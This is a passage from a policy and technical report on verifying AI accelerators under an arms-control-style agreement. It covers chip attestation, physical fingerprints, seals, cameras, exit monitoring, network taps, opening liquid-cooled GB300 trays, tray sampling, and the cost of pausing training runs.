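The test is useful only if the inspectors choose the machine. The operator then drains it (moves its work elsewhere) and runs a calculation that starts from random numbers the inspectors have just supplied. The inspectors can run the same calculation on a reference chip and compare the answers and the times. They can also fill the memory with random data and read it back, which would expose a cheaper chip with less memory.

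The answer to a test calculation might come from a real accelerator somewhere else. To rule this out, inspectors can have the operator disconnect the tray from the rest of the network during the test and can monitor its power draw, which should rise by several kilowatts when four large GPUs start working. The calculation may take only a minute or two, but clearing the machine's existing jobs and returning it to service take longer. In a rack-scale system, the interruption may affect much more than one tray.

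A machine that passes this check has real computing power, so the check works well against replicas and mislabeled chips. It does little against tampering, because a chip with altered firmware would also pass.

### Having the chip sign a challenge

The strongest closed-rack check uses a private key inside the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how this works on Nvidia's H100 from patents, public documents and experiments. Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU's fuses during manufacturing. Nobody can change it afterward, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. The GPU signs its reports with a second key derived from the chip's built-in identity.

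The exchange is called attestation. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's post on Nvidia's support forum, outlines the steps:

1. The inspector generates a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The GPU returns a signed report containing measurements of its software. A measurement is a short number computed from the code, and changing even one bit of the code changes it.
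3. The inspector checks that the GPU's certificate traces back to Nvidia and is still valid.
4. The inspector uses the certificate to check the signature on the report.
5. The inspector compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia supplies for approved versions.

The nonce makes a signed report much stronger evidence than a serial number. Anyone who has seen a serial number can repeat it, but yesterday's signed report is useless today because it contains the wrong nonce. A replica without the key cannot produce a valid report. Other people can check the signed reports later, which makes a friendly auditor less useful to a cheater.

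The method also covers network cards and the switches that link GPUs, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Checking this hardware would matter under an agreement that limited the connections between groups of chips, because a cheater might alter only the network.

Signing takes little computing, so a chip could probably do it without stopping its work. Setting up attestation may be more disruptive. Nvidia built GPU attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode that encrypts a customer's data so the operator cannot read it. Gu and colleagues found that a change to this mode takes effect only when the GPU resets. If chips are running outside the mode, an inspector who needs it would have to wait for a reset. The tenant may also have to cooperate, because the GPU's driver then runs inside the tenant's protected virtual machine. It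 would be easier to require attestation from the day a chip enters service.

Regular attestation would also help detect altered firmware, which an operator can remove before even a short-notice visit. If the inspecting body sent challenges at random times all year and kept the signed replies, the operator would get no warning and could not change the record later.

Attestation does not show where the chip is, so an operator could pass the challenge to a chip in another building and relay its reply. Inspectors in the hall can test for this by choosing a tray, having a technician disconnect it, and checking that the four identities registered to that tray stop responding while the rest continue. This interrupts the tray's work, so this check, too, is suited to a small sample.

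### Why a valid signature is not enough

Attestation confirms less in an inspection than Nvidia says it does, because the chip's owner may be cheating. Nvidia describes it as confirming that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended".

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the attestation report as a signed measurement of the software "loaded at launch". If someone exploits a flaw to change what the chip does after launch, the measurement can still match.

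The measurements also cover only code and settings. According to Nvidia's document on network devices, one value in a device's certificate covers its hardware configuration and the first piece of firmware that can change. This value can help reveal altered settings, but it doesn't describe the circuits. A chip cannot measure a part soldered beside it, and a chip with a flaw built into its silicon at the factory would still have a valid certificate.

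The signature may not come from the component being checked. Nvidia stores the identity key of some devices in a separate security chip. A valid signature then shows that the security chip is genuine, and the inspector has to trust that chip's connection to everything else.

Key theft is the most serious problem. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's design is not meant to defend against sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections. They add that these attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is reassuring for a bank renting a few GPUs in someone else's building, but much less so for an inspector, because the operator has plenty of chips to practice on. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, though they say it is hard to be confident.

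The harm from stolen keys depends on how many an attacker can steal. Each GPU has its own key, so an attacker who must open the package to get it would have to repeat the work for every chip it wants to impersonate. That might be practical for ten chips but not for ten thousand. A software flaw that let the attacker read keys without opening the package would be far worse. Nvidia can revoke certificates, and its *GPU Claims* lists revocation among the results a verifier receives, but someone has to discover the theft first.

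A state that distrusts the United States can also object that the certificates and reference values come from an American company. Adding a second verifier doesn't necessarily solve this. In a combined system that Intel documents, Intel runs one verification service and Nvidia runs the other, but Nvidia's service checks the GPU against Nvidia's own reference values. Outsiders also have trouble examining the design. Gu and colleagues could not determine from public information which of two processors in the GPU handles attestation.

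### Physical fingerprints

A physical fingerprint is harder to copy than a key because it is a pattern in the silicon itself. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and some of their circuits run slightly faster than others. In *DrawnApart* (2022), Laor and colleagues used such differences to tell apart graphics processors of the same model, with only code running in a web browser.

The maker or the inspecting body would record each accelerator's timing pattern before delivery. Inspectors could later run the same timing test on a machine they choose and compare the results. If somebody had moved a chip's key to another chip, the signature would still be valid, but the timing pattern would not match the record.

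Laor and colleagues tested consumer devices, and it is unclear how well their method would work on data center accelerators that run hot for years. Heat, aging and software updates can all change a chip's timing. Even with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, inspectors would wrongly flag 200 chips in a cluster of 200,000. The operator might also replay timings recorded from the original chip, so inspectors would have to vary the test and watch the machine run it. Because the machine's normal work has to pause during the test, fingerprinting is better suited to a few randomly chosen or suspicious chips than to a whole cluster.

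## Seals, cameras and exit checks between visits

When inspectors open a tray and find nothing wrong, that result covers only the day of the inspection. If they can later show that nobody has opened or exchanged the tray since, the result still stands and they can leave the tray shut. According to ESARDA (2021), the European association for nuclear safeguards research, one function of seals and surveillance is to preserve earlier measurements, which reduces the need to repeat them. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* adds that seals and cameras lower the cost of inspections and interfere less with a plant's normal work. Operators who dislike having their racks opened therefore have a reason to accept seals and cameras that stay in the hall.

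### Seals on trays and racks

An inspector fixes a seal across an opening, and the seal should break or visibly change if somebody opens whatever it holds shut. It also needs an identifier that is hard to copy, or an intruder could replace it with a new one.

The IAEA uses about 20,000 single-use metal seals a year, according to its *Equipment Used in Safeguards*. An inspector removes each seal and sends it back to the agency, where analysts check that it is the original and that nobody has tampered with it. The agency also has about 1,000 fiber-optic seals in the field, which inspectors can check on the spot. They photograph each seal's unique signature after installing it and compare that photograph with a new one on every later visit.

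The most useful place for a seal on a tray is across the lid, because anyone altering the boards has to lift it. A second seal joining the tray to the rack would show whether somebody had pulled the tray out. Neither seal would reveal a firmware change made over the network.

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied more than 200 seal designs, including expensive electronic ones, and defeated all of them quickly with simple tools. Johnston argued that a seal's effectiveness depends on how inspectors use it, and that inspectors notice more if they have practiced on tampered examples. A tamper-proof enclosure around the whole server might help, but Baker and colleagues list such enclosures among the things engineers still have to design. Inspectors can open a tray less often if its seal is unbroken, but they should still open some sealed trays.

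Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a likely removal route with two independent devices, such as a seal and a camera. If each device misses one intrusion in ten and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same intrusion only one time in a hundred. In a data center the failures may well be related, because the same technicians work near both devices.

### Twenty-five broken seals a day

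Many nuclear containers stay shut for months or years, but AI servers need frequent repairs. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips and about 9 percent of them need service each year, roughly what failure records from one large training run imply. That makes 9,000 repairs a year. If each repair means opening a sealed four-chip tray, technicians would break about 25 seals a day for legitimate reasons.

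The table shows how long seals would last if failures struck trays at random.

| Where the seal goes | Seals needed | Unbroken after 30 days | Unbroken after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tray | 25,000 | 97% | 70% |
| Each 72-GPU rack | About 1,390 | 59% | 0.2% |

At this rate, technicians would open the average rack six or seven times a year, so sealing whole racks is almost useless. Sealing the trays works much better.

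The share of seals that survive between visits depends heavily on how often technicians service the racks. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a 100,000-chip cluster would have little more than one replacement a day, and 72 percent of rack seals would survive the year. But the rate is based on only about five GPUs a year, and it leaves out repairs in which technicians open a tray without replacing a GPU.

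The number of seals is also a problem. One cluster would need 25,000 tray seals, and the IAEA verified 26,000 seals in all of 2023. Inspectors couldn't send that many to a laboratory, so they would need seals they can read in place and would probably check only a sample on each visit.

Each broken seal also needs an explanation that the operator could not have invented afterward. Before opening a tray, the operator could send the inspecting body a notice naming the tray, the fault and the technician. After the repair, it would identify the parts removed and installed. If a reviewer took 20 minutes to compare each record with camera footage, checking a day's repairs at a single cluster would take just over eight hours, or about one full shift every day of the year.

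Somebody also has to reseal trays after repairs. Unless inspectors are based on site, the simplest rule is to leave a repaired tray unsealed until their next visit. With monthly visits, about 750 of the 25,000 trays would need resealing each time.

Even so, the seals would save a lot of work. Suppose the operator used repairs as cover to alter 38 trays, about 5 percent of the 750 opened that month. Without seals, inspectors would have to open about 1,900 of the 25,000 trays for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered tray. If they could rely on the unbroken seals, they would need to examine only about 56 of the 750 opened trays for the same chance.

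### Cameras over the aisles

A camera over an aisle records which tray somebody pulled out and when, and perhaps who did it. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own cameras than use the operator's. Inspectors would point these cameras at the chips to catch anyone swapping them, tampering with them, or changing the limits on connections between groups of them.

The IAEA sets its cameras to take pictures often enough that a moved item appears in at least two, which shows the direction it went. The cameras can detect changes in the scene, so reviewers can skip footage in which nothing happens. Some systems send pictures to the agency, while others store them for inspectors to review on site. A data center operator would probably insist on keeping footage in the building, since it would show the hall's layout and staff. Inspectors could seal the recorder and look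 only at the minutes around each repair.

The IAEA finds cameras most effective in storage areas where little happens, such as spent nuclear fuel ponds. A server hall with 25 repairs a day, plus cleaning and cabling, is harder to monitor. The IAEA also reported in 1977 that its cameras could show a shipping cask moving but not how many fuel elements were inside. Similarly, an aisle camera can show a technician lifting a lid but may miss what the technician does to the board. The footage is therefore better for choosing which trays to examine than for ruling out tampering.

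A large cluster would also need many cameras by nuclear standards. If each camera covers one side of ten racks and inspectors want to see both the front and back, a 100,000-chip cluster needs about 280 cameras. By comparison, the IAEA maintained 1,376 cameras at nuclear facilities worldwide in 2023.

A camera can fail by being blocked or by showing something false. To guard against AI-generated footage, Avellar recommends cameras that prove their identity with a key stored in their hardware. Each camera should also be in view of another, so that anyone interfering with it is recorded. Laser scanners could detect movement across an invisible boundary around the racks without relying on pictures, and nuclear inspectors already use such a system. However, the IAEA's cameras are not sold commercially, and Avellar could not confirm that the most suitable commercial model adds times and locations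 to its footage. The hardware key also shows only which camera took a picture, not whether somebody staged the scene.

### Watching the doors

Inspectors could instead watch the doors that hardware passes through. The best precedent is the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles of shorter and intermediate range. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* recounts that each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could not go inside. AI operators might like that restriction, because inspectors at the door would learn very little about the cluster.

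American inspectors watched a plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, that had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar railcars. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes shifts of four people who monitored road vehicles and railcars leaving the plant, while inspectors patrolled a 4.7-kilometer perimeter. The inspectors compiled their measurements in a monthly report, and each government kept an original. An X-ray machine called CargoScan was meant to measure the missile's second stage inside its railcar. Eight times a year, the inspectors could have a canister opened and look at the missile. Combining routine outside checks with a few random openings would also suit sealed trays.

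The arrangement broke down briefly in 1990. The inspectors had arrived in July 1988, but CargoScan's final equipment was not in place until January 1990, and the Soviet side then disputed the operating procedures. When a missile railcar left the plant on March 1, Soviet officials refused an American request to scan it. The railcar stayed under American watch for eight days, the Federation of American Scientists reports, before Soviet officials took it away. Two more left the same day without a scan, although inspectors measured them by hand. The US secretary of state protested, and the machine was working by the end of the month. A chip regime could avoid some of this by testing its equipment before the agreement starts and by requiring a disputed item to stay where it is until the two sides settle the dispute.

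American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009, in later years under the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) reported that Russia wanted no such monitoring in the next agreement. New START, the 2010 successor, replaced the monitoring with a duty to report certain missile movements within 48 hours, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) attributes the new treaty's lighter rules partly to a wish to reduce cost and complexity. Rivals can therefore agree to permanent inspectors at a site's exits, but the host may want them removed once it can renegotiate.

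Chips are also much easier to carry than missiles. At the American plant in Magna, Utah, Soviet inspectors checked cargo more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. A tray fits on a cart and a single accelerator fits in a backpack, so guards would have to search people as well as vehicles. The most secure AI sites may already have entrances suited to this. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for vestibules at every entry point that stop one person from following another through. If one part came in and another went out for each of the 25 daily repairs, guards would have to identify about 50 parts a day. The operator could reduce that number by bringing in spares once a week and keeping them in a storeroom whose contents inspectors count.

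Watching the doors works best against the removal or swapping of chips. It works less well against tampering, because someone can rewrite firmware or alter a board without carrying anything noticeable through the door. Scher and colleagues take a similar view in their draft treaty. They think monitoring from the perimeter can give some clues about a data center's work, but reasonable assurance would probably require a combination of tamper-proof cameras, safeguards on the chips and inspectors on site.

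### Checking the building against its plans

Exit checks do little good if inspectors don't know where all the exits are. The INF Treaty's inspection protocol allowed a monitored plant at most two exits besides the main one, with sensors on both. Nuclear inspectors also compare plants with the designs their owners have declared, a process called design information verification. The IAEA (2025) reported doing this at many Iranian facilities that the June 2025 military attacks had not affected.

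Inspectors would walk through the data center with its building drawings and look for doors, cables and power feeds that the drawings leave out. An undeclared fiber could connect the cluster to chips in another building, and an unexplained power feed could supply a hidden room. Electricity use can expose replica servers. It can also reveal undeclared chips, although Scher and Thiergart note that this is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips.

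The inspectors would keep a corrected set of drawings for the next team. Those drawings go out of date whenever the operator adds a hall or reroutes cables, which happens often at a growing site. Operators would have to report such changes before making them, and the best time to inspect them would be while walls and floors are still open.

### A design that does not depend on honest chips

All these tools are meant to show that nobody has altered the chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to make that question matter less. Cankaya expects that rival states will never trust each other's processors, and proposes to check the chips' work through the data that enters and leaves the servers:

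1. Devices called network taps sit on the links between the AI servers and the outside. They compute hashes of the traffic, which are short numbers that change if the data changes.
2. The foreign verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the facility.
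4. Computers trusted by each side rerun the declared work, compare the output, and check that the work followed the rules.
5. The result leaves the facility only if both sides' computers agree.

The verifier never relies on what a chip reports about itself, so an operator who rewrote the firmware would gain little unless they could also get the results of hidden work out by some other route.

Inspectors would still examine hardware, but it would be much simpler. The taps depend on optical splitters, the simplest of which are strands of glass fused together that an inspector can check under a microscope. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small engineering team, plus fairly cheap parts. That device would only capture evidence, and building the computers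 that rerun the work is a separate and harder job.

The design needs very good physical security. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters, the devices they touch, the taps' cabling and the outside perimeter. Sensors would also detect radio or sound signals that could carry data past the taps. Inspectors would check the splitters, sensors and any seals at random. Cankaya treats seals as a helpful extra layer, because full assurance against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely soon, "if ever".

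Much of that work would fall on guards. If two guards watched each of the 25 daily repairs for two hours, the work would take 100 guard-hours a day, or about 20 full-time staff. The gates, cameras and perimeter would need more guards. Votkinsk had up to 30 resident inspectors, so the number is plausible, and the wages would be small compared with the billions of dollars a cluster costs. Finding guards whom both sides trust would be harder. Cankaya suggests teams of guards from different backgrounds who watch each other.

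Installers have even more responsibility than guards, whose mistakes may expose one tray, because missing a link during installation leaves everything that passes through it unchecked. The verifier wouldn't notice any missing hashes, since a link without a tap never produces any. Cankaya leaves the procedure for secure installation to later work, so for now somebody would have to trace every cable against the building's plans. Somebody would also have to watch the doors, because the taps can't distinguish a chip that has left the building from one that is switched off, since neither sends traffic.

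## Opening a liquid-cooled rack and taking out a tray

Seals and cameras can reduce how many trays inspectors need to open, but they can't show what is on the boards inside. For that, a technician has to shut down a tray, pull it out and take off its lid. Manufacturers publish instructions for much of this work because technicians already do it when a tray fails. They publish much less about looking under the cooling hardware, where the accelerators are.

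### How the rack is built

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a useful example because Lenovo sells a version of it and puts the service instructions online. Each of the rack's 18 compute trays holds four GPUs and two general-purpose processors (CPUs), according to Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*. Nine more trays hold the switches that link the GPUs, and six or eight shelves supply power. The rack draws 135 kilowatts, and up to 155 at peak. A compute tray is only 44 millimeters high but weighs 29 kilograms. The full rack weighs about 1.36 metric tons, according to a vendor's page, iFactory's *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide*.

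The connections that join the trays into one machine are at the back of the rack. A metal bar up the middle delivers power at about 50 volts and can carry 1,400 amps. Pipes on the left and right carry coolant to and from every tray, at a static pressure of 30 psi (about two atmospheres) where the trays connect. Four upright cartridges hold more than 5,000 copper cables that connect the GPUs to the switches.

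Each tray connects to the rack's power, coolant and GPU network through blind-mate connectors, which line up and lock when someone pushes the tray in. Pulling the tray out therefore disconnects all three at once. The coolant connectors close as they separate, so coolant can keep flowing to the other trays.

The connections are tight. When Nvidia (2024) contributed the designs of the closely related GB200 rack to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, it said the frame had to withstand 6,000 pounds of force from components pressing together. Spread evenly over 27 trays, that would be about 220 pounds each, so a tray that goes in crooked could do real damage. The shared designs could help inspectors notice anything bolted into a rack that doesn't belong there. They cover only the rack and the trays' mechanical layout, so checking the boards would require circuit-level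 references from Nvidia.

### From a running machine to an open tray

Shutting down a tray erases its memory, which may include altered code that someone loaded while the machine was running, so inspectors should finish their network checks first. The operator then moves the tray's work elsewhere and turns the tray off.

The table shows what happens to a GB300 tray from there. The times come from Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* and *Install a compute tray to the rack*, which give very few.

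| Stage | Time Lenovo gives | What comes into view |
|---|---|---|
| Move work away and shut down the tray | None | Nothing |
| Unplug the front cables and slide the tray onto a lift | None | The rear connectors and the empty slot |
| Take off the lid | None | Drives, network cards, management controllers, the power board and the uncovered parts of the main boards |
| Blow out the coolant and fill the tray with nitrogen, if necessary | About 5 minutes of air, then at least 5 seconds of nitrogen | Nothing |
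| Lift the cold plates | No instructions for this rack | The tops of the GPUs and CPUs, and the small parts around them |
| Replace the thermal material and refit the plates | No instructions for this rack | Nothing new |
| Test for leaks and refill with coolant | None for the whole job | Nothing new |
| Slide the tray in, reconnect it and run diagnostics | None | Whether the tray still works |

Removing the tray is fairly simple. The technician opens two handles, slides the tray out until it stops, presses a latch on each side and moves the tray onto a lift. The technician then covers the four GPU-network connectors and caps the two coolant connectors.

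Lenovo's next step is to drain the tray, because the instructions are written for a failed tray going back for repair. This requires an air compressor, a nitrogen cylinder, several sets of hoses and two five-liter containers. An inspector who only wants to look under the lid could probably skip this step, since the tray's coolant loop stays closed. The lid comes off without tools. Two experienced technicians might have a tray open within half an hour of shutting it down, although that is an estimate, not a manufacturer's figure.

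Lenovo also warns against leaving several trays open at once, because the rack could become unstable. Inspectors should therefore examine trays from the same rack one at a time.

### What inspectors can see with the lid off

An open tray exposes many of the places where somebody could add hardware. Inspectors would look for extra wires, unfamiliar components and fresh solder, especially near the memory chips that store firmware. They could also check the wiring to the security chips that hold some devices' identity keys, although part of it may be hidden in the board's inner layers.

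Inspectors need something to compare the tray with, because two genuine trays can look different. For example, Lenovo Press lists compatible data drives from five manufacturers. According to Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines*, customers can enter a serial number on Lenovo's support site to get a list of parts for their rack. This list would help inspectors check drives and network cards, but it would be less useful for components the size of a grain of rice. Inspectors would have to compare those with detailed photographs of a genuine board from the same production version. Software could mark the differences between these photographs and the inspectors' own, and a person would then decide which differences matter.

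With the lid off, an inspector can get a good look at the supporting electronics, but cold plates still hide the GPUs, the CPUs and some of the network chips. These plates are metal blocks that sit directly on the chips and have coolant flowing through them. The underside of each main board is also hidden because it faces the floor of the tray.

### Lifting the cold plates

No public Lenovo procedure covers lifting the cold plates in this rack. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* has entries for the compute tray, its drives and the power bar, but none for an individual GPU, a main board or a cold plate. The contents of Nvidia's service manual for its own GB200 rack cover only power supplies, power-shelf modules and drives. Nvidia and its partners must have instructions for their own repair staff, and an inspection regime would need access to them.

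Lenovo's instructions for the GB200 NVL4, a different product with related chips, give some idea of the work:

- Lenovo's *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board* calls for special fixtures to remove and install a connecting board, a handle assembly for the cold plates, and a torque wrench.
- Lenovo's *Remove the host board* adds thermal grease. It also tells technicians to support the water loop, which is the joined set of plates and pipes, with a carrier whenever they move it.
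- Lenovo's *Install the water loop* has technicians install new pads between the loop and the smaller components if the old ones are missing or damaged.

The grease and pads fill tiny gaps so that heat can pass from the chips to the cold plates. Lifting a plate disturbs that layer, so the technician has to clean it off and apply a new one evenly. A GB300 GPU can draw 1,400 watts, so a poorly covered patch could make the chip slow down or fail.

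Inspectors can then see the top of each GPU package and the small components around it. They can check the markings, although a careful counterfeiter could copy those. They still can't see the inside of the package or the solder joints underneath it. They would also have to take the board out of the tray to see its back.

A pressure test for leaks should be compulsory after someone has moved the water loop, although Lenovo treats it as optional for an incoming tray. The technician compares the tray's nitrogen pressure with the reading on its tag. Lenovo notes that the pressure falls over time even without a leak, so technicians need to know the normal rate to recognize a leak. After the test, they pump in coolant until the bubbles stop, and open and close a valve three to five times to release trapped air.

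Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that one person needed about two and a half hours to assemble a tray of this generation in the factory, so taking one completely apart and rebuilding it might take about five hours. An inspection would undo only part of the assembly, so two to four hours at a bench seems a reasonable guess, plus however long the operator runs diagnostics. A first attempt in a noisy server hall would be slower.

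The machine doesn't have to sit idle for all of that time. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to at least 2 percent of those in use, or 1,000 spares for a 200,000-chip cluster. A technician could slide a spare into the slot and let the inspectors keep the original for the afternoon. Inspectors would need to check the spare first, because the operator could otherwise use the inspection to install an altered tray. They should also leave enough spares for ordinary repairs.

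Lifting the cold plates takes more effort than opening a tray, so it makes sense for inspectors to do it on only some of the trays they open. They could choose most of these at random and add any tray whose boards look wrong.

### Infrared and X-ray images

Once the cold plates are off, inspectors may be able to see a little way into a chip without taking it to a laboratory, because silicon blocks visible light but lets some infrared through. In 2023, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang used an infrared light and a modified digital camera to photograph the circuitry of chips already soldered to boards. The equipment was cheap, and the method left the chips working.

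An inspector needs a clear view of the back of the silicon to photograph it, and only some accelerators offer one. *Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2025) describes a TPUv3 package with a lid over the chip and a TPUv4 package with bare silicon that touches the cold plate. An inspector could wipe the grease off bare silicon and photograph it, but a metal lid would block the light.

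Infrared imaging also has limited resolution, because the light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of about a micrometer, while the smallest features on a modern accelerator are tens of nanometers across. A photograph could show whether the large blocks of circuitry are in the same places as on a reference chip. That would reveal a different chip in a copied package, but not a few altered transistors. The memory stacked beside the processor is also hard to image this way, because each layer obscures those below it.

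X-rays are better suited to the parts that infrared can't reach. A portable unit could reveal a component hidden under a package, or a wire that doesn't appear in an image of a genuine board. Inspectors would get clearer images with the cold plates removed, since copper absorbs X-rays. Even then, everything from the top of the package to the bottom of the board overlaps in a single image, so they might need to take images from several angles. The circuits inside the chip would still be far too small to see. High doses can damage electronics or corrupt stored data, so an operator could reasonably ask for a trial on a spare tray first.

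Both methods would therefore fit between open-tray and laboratory examinations. They could help inspectors decide which chips to send to a laboratory, but a clean image wouldn't rule out tampering.

### Other machines

**Air-cooled servers.** Older AI servers usually hold eight GPUs and cool them with fans, so there is no coolant to spill, but reaching the chips still takes work. In Dell's instructions for a server with eight A100 GPUs, the technician removes the heatsinks in a set order, including six on the chips that link the GPUs, and then releases 16 screws to free the board underneath. Dell warns "Do not remove any GPUs" because it replaces the whole board. The contents of Nvidia's manual for its eight-GPU H100 system include no procedure for replacing a GPU either.

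Lenovo's *Remove rear B200 GPU* describes one exception, a server from which technicians can remove one GPU at a time. The job requires two people and a lift that can support 181 kilograms. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU complex* adds a reusable service kit and a torque screwdriver to the required equipment, and maps each numbered socket to its GPU number in software. Inspectors could use that map to match the chip in front of them to the one that signed a challenge earlier.

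Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, should be easier to open, but Nvidia's figures for how much easier don't agree. Nvidia (2026) advertised "up to 18x faster assembly and servicing" than the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. In *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, Aubrey applied the 18x figure to service time alone. But in *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems*, part of the same product launch, Boyle promised servicing only three times as fast.

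The times Nvidia has given are for building trays in a factory. Tom's Hardware reports five minutes with robots, compared with two and a half hours by hand. A speaker at Nvidia's lab gave Fast Company Middle East a similar comparison, and Nvidia's later blog post on Vera Rubin gives an assembly time of one minute. A robot's speed on a production line is a poor guide to how quickly a technician can open a tray beside a rack. The threefold figure is a better basis for planning inspections until an operator publishes repair times.

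The new Vera Rubin tray is likely to be somewhat easier to inspect. A circuit board down the middle replaces most internal cables, and the tray has no hoses or fans, so inspectors should see more and technicians should have fewer parts to put back. The GPUs are still under cold plates, though, and Aubrey confirms that the tray must go offline for maintenance. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that the rack can keep running while someone removes a switch tray, which would make the network hardware easier to inspect. Several cloud companies had Vera Rubin racks running by July 2026, so inspectors would soon encounter both generations.

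Removing a tray from Google's Ironwood TPU rack involves more cables. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) describes 64 chips arranged in a 4×4×4 cube. Inside the rack, 80 copper cables and 64 circuit-board traces link neighboring chips, and 96 optical fibers lead out of the rack.

Those numbers fit trays of four chips arranged in a square. Each chip has six links, two of which would run on the board. The other four would leave the tray by cable or fiber, making 16 per tray. A technician might have to disconnect all 16 and put each one back in the right place, whereas an Nvidia tray makes its GPU connections by sliding into the rack. Makhija lists crowded front cabling as a challenge for future designs.

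The CPUs that control the TPUs are in separate host trays, so inspectors would have to open two kinds of tray for a full examination. They would also depend on Google for equipment. Padilla and Iyengar write that liquid cooling calls for custom, certified service tools, some of which companies may have to develop themselves.

### Why inspectors should sample trays

Inspecting a single GPU picked at random in a GB300 rack requires shutting down and removing the tray that holds it and three others. Lenovo Press says that the CPU is soldered on and that replacing it means replacing the entire module, which also carries two GPUs. If inspectors took one chip to a laboratory, the operator would probably lose the whole board.

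Once inspectors have pulled out a tray, they may as well examine all four GPUs, which makes the number of chips examined a misleading measure of thoroughness. Suppose an operator has altered 1 percent of the chips in a very large cluster, and inspectors examine 100 trays holding 400 GPUs. If the altered chips are scattered at random, the inspectors have about a 98 percent chance of opening a tray that contains one. If the operator instead altered every chip in 1 percent of the trays, the chance falls to 63 percent, because the 400 chips amount to only 100 independent draws.

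An operator who knows this will concentrate the alterations in as few trays as possible. Inspectors should therefore set their sample size in trays and assume the alterations are concentrated this way. The same applies to eight-GPU servers, where the unit would be the server or its GPU board.

### Damage, warranty and who does the handling

The most obvious danger is a leak. Lenovo requires eye protection, gloves and a spill kit, and warns that working near live equipment with wet hands can cause electric shock. The rack has a drip pan, and operators can add leak detectors. Coolant that escapes from one tray could still reach the trays below, so technicians should open the coolant loop at a bench rather than in front of a running rack.

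Connectors are easier to damage and harder to watch. Lenovo says not to install a tray if any connector is damaged, missing or dirty, so a bit of debris could put a tray out of service, and a tray is probably worth well over $100,000. Damage to the rack's own connectors could be worse, because replacing a cable cartridge could stop all 72 GPUs. Each compute tray has four network connectors and the rack has four cartridges, so each cartridge probably serves every tray.

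Static electricity can weaken a component without breaking it immediately, which makes blame hard to assign. At the failure rate used earlier for seals, about 3 of every 100 four-chip trays that inspectors opened would need a repair within a month even if nobody had made a mistake. The operator and the inspecting body could avoid disputes over individual trays by comparing the failure rate of inspected trays with that of similar unopened ones, and agreeing in advance on compensation for any excess.

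Warranties create a related problem. Lenovo covers GB300 trays for three or five years. Its guidelines limit service work to Lenovo-certified technicians and others who have the technical information, understand the risks and accept responsibility. An operator would understandably worry that Lenovo could blame a later failure on the inspection and refuse to pay. The simplest solution is for the manufacturer to agree in writing, before inspections begin, that work by certified technicians under its own procedures will not void the warranty. A government could require this as a condition of sale or export.

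Inspectors should direct the work without touching the hardware. This protects the warranty and avoids most disputes over who caused any damage, but the technicians handling the tray may be helping the operator cheat. One could quietly remove a small added component while lifting a cold plate. Inspectors can make this difficult by keeping the tray in sight from the rack to the bench, filming the bench from above, and photographing the boards before anyone reaches inside.

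Inspectors could also ask the manufacturer to send technicians, who would know the hardware better than most operators' staff and have less reason to hide an operator's tampering. These technicians aren't neutral, because the operator is their employer's customer, and a state worried about flaws introduced at the factory would trust them even less. In that case, the inspecting body could have its own technicians trained and certified on each model, and use them for the few trays where the cold plates have to come off.

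## What it costs to stop chips during a training run

A tray holds only four accelerators, so leaving it idle for an afternoon's inspection costs the operator little. Most of the cost comes from other chips working on the same job, which may also have to stop. In a large training run, these can include every other chip in the cluster.

### Why one missing tray can stop a run

Developers usually train large models synchronously, which means that all the chips exchange results at every step. *SPARe* (2026), a paper about keeping very large runs going when hardware fails, describes the usual arrangement. The operator divides the chips into groups, and each group holds a full copy of the model. The model is too big for one chip, so each chip in a group stores a piece of it. A training step then has four parts:

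1. Each group receives a different portion of the training data.
2. The chips in a group process that data together and calculate a gradient, which is a list of small corrections to the model.
3. Chips that hold the same piece of the model in different groups exchange their gradients and average them. With K groups, the average is (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K.
4. Every group applies the average, so all the copies of the model stay identical.

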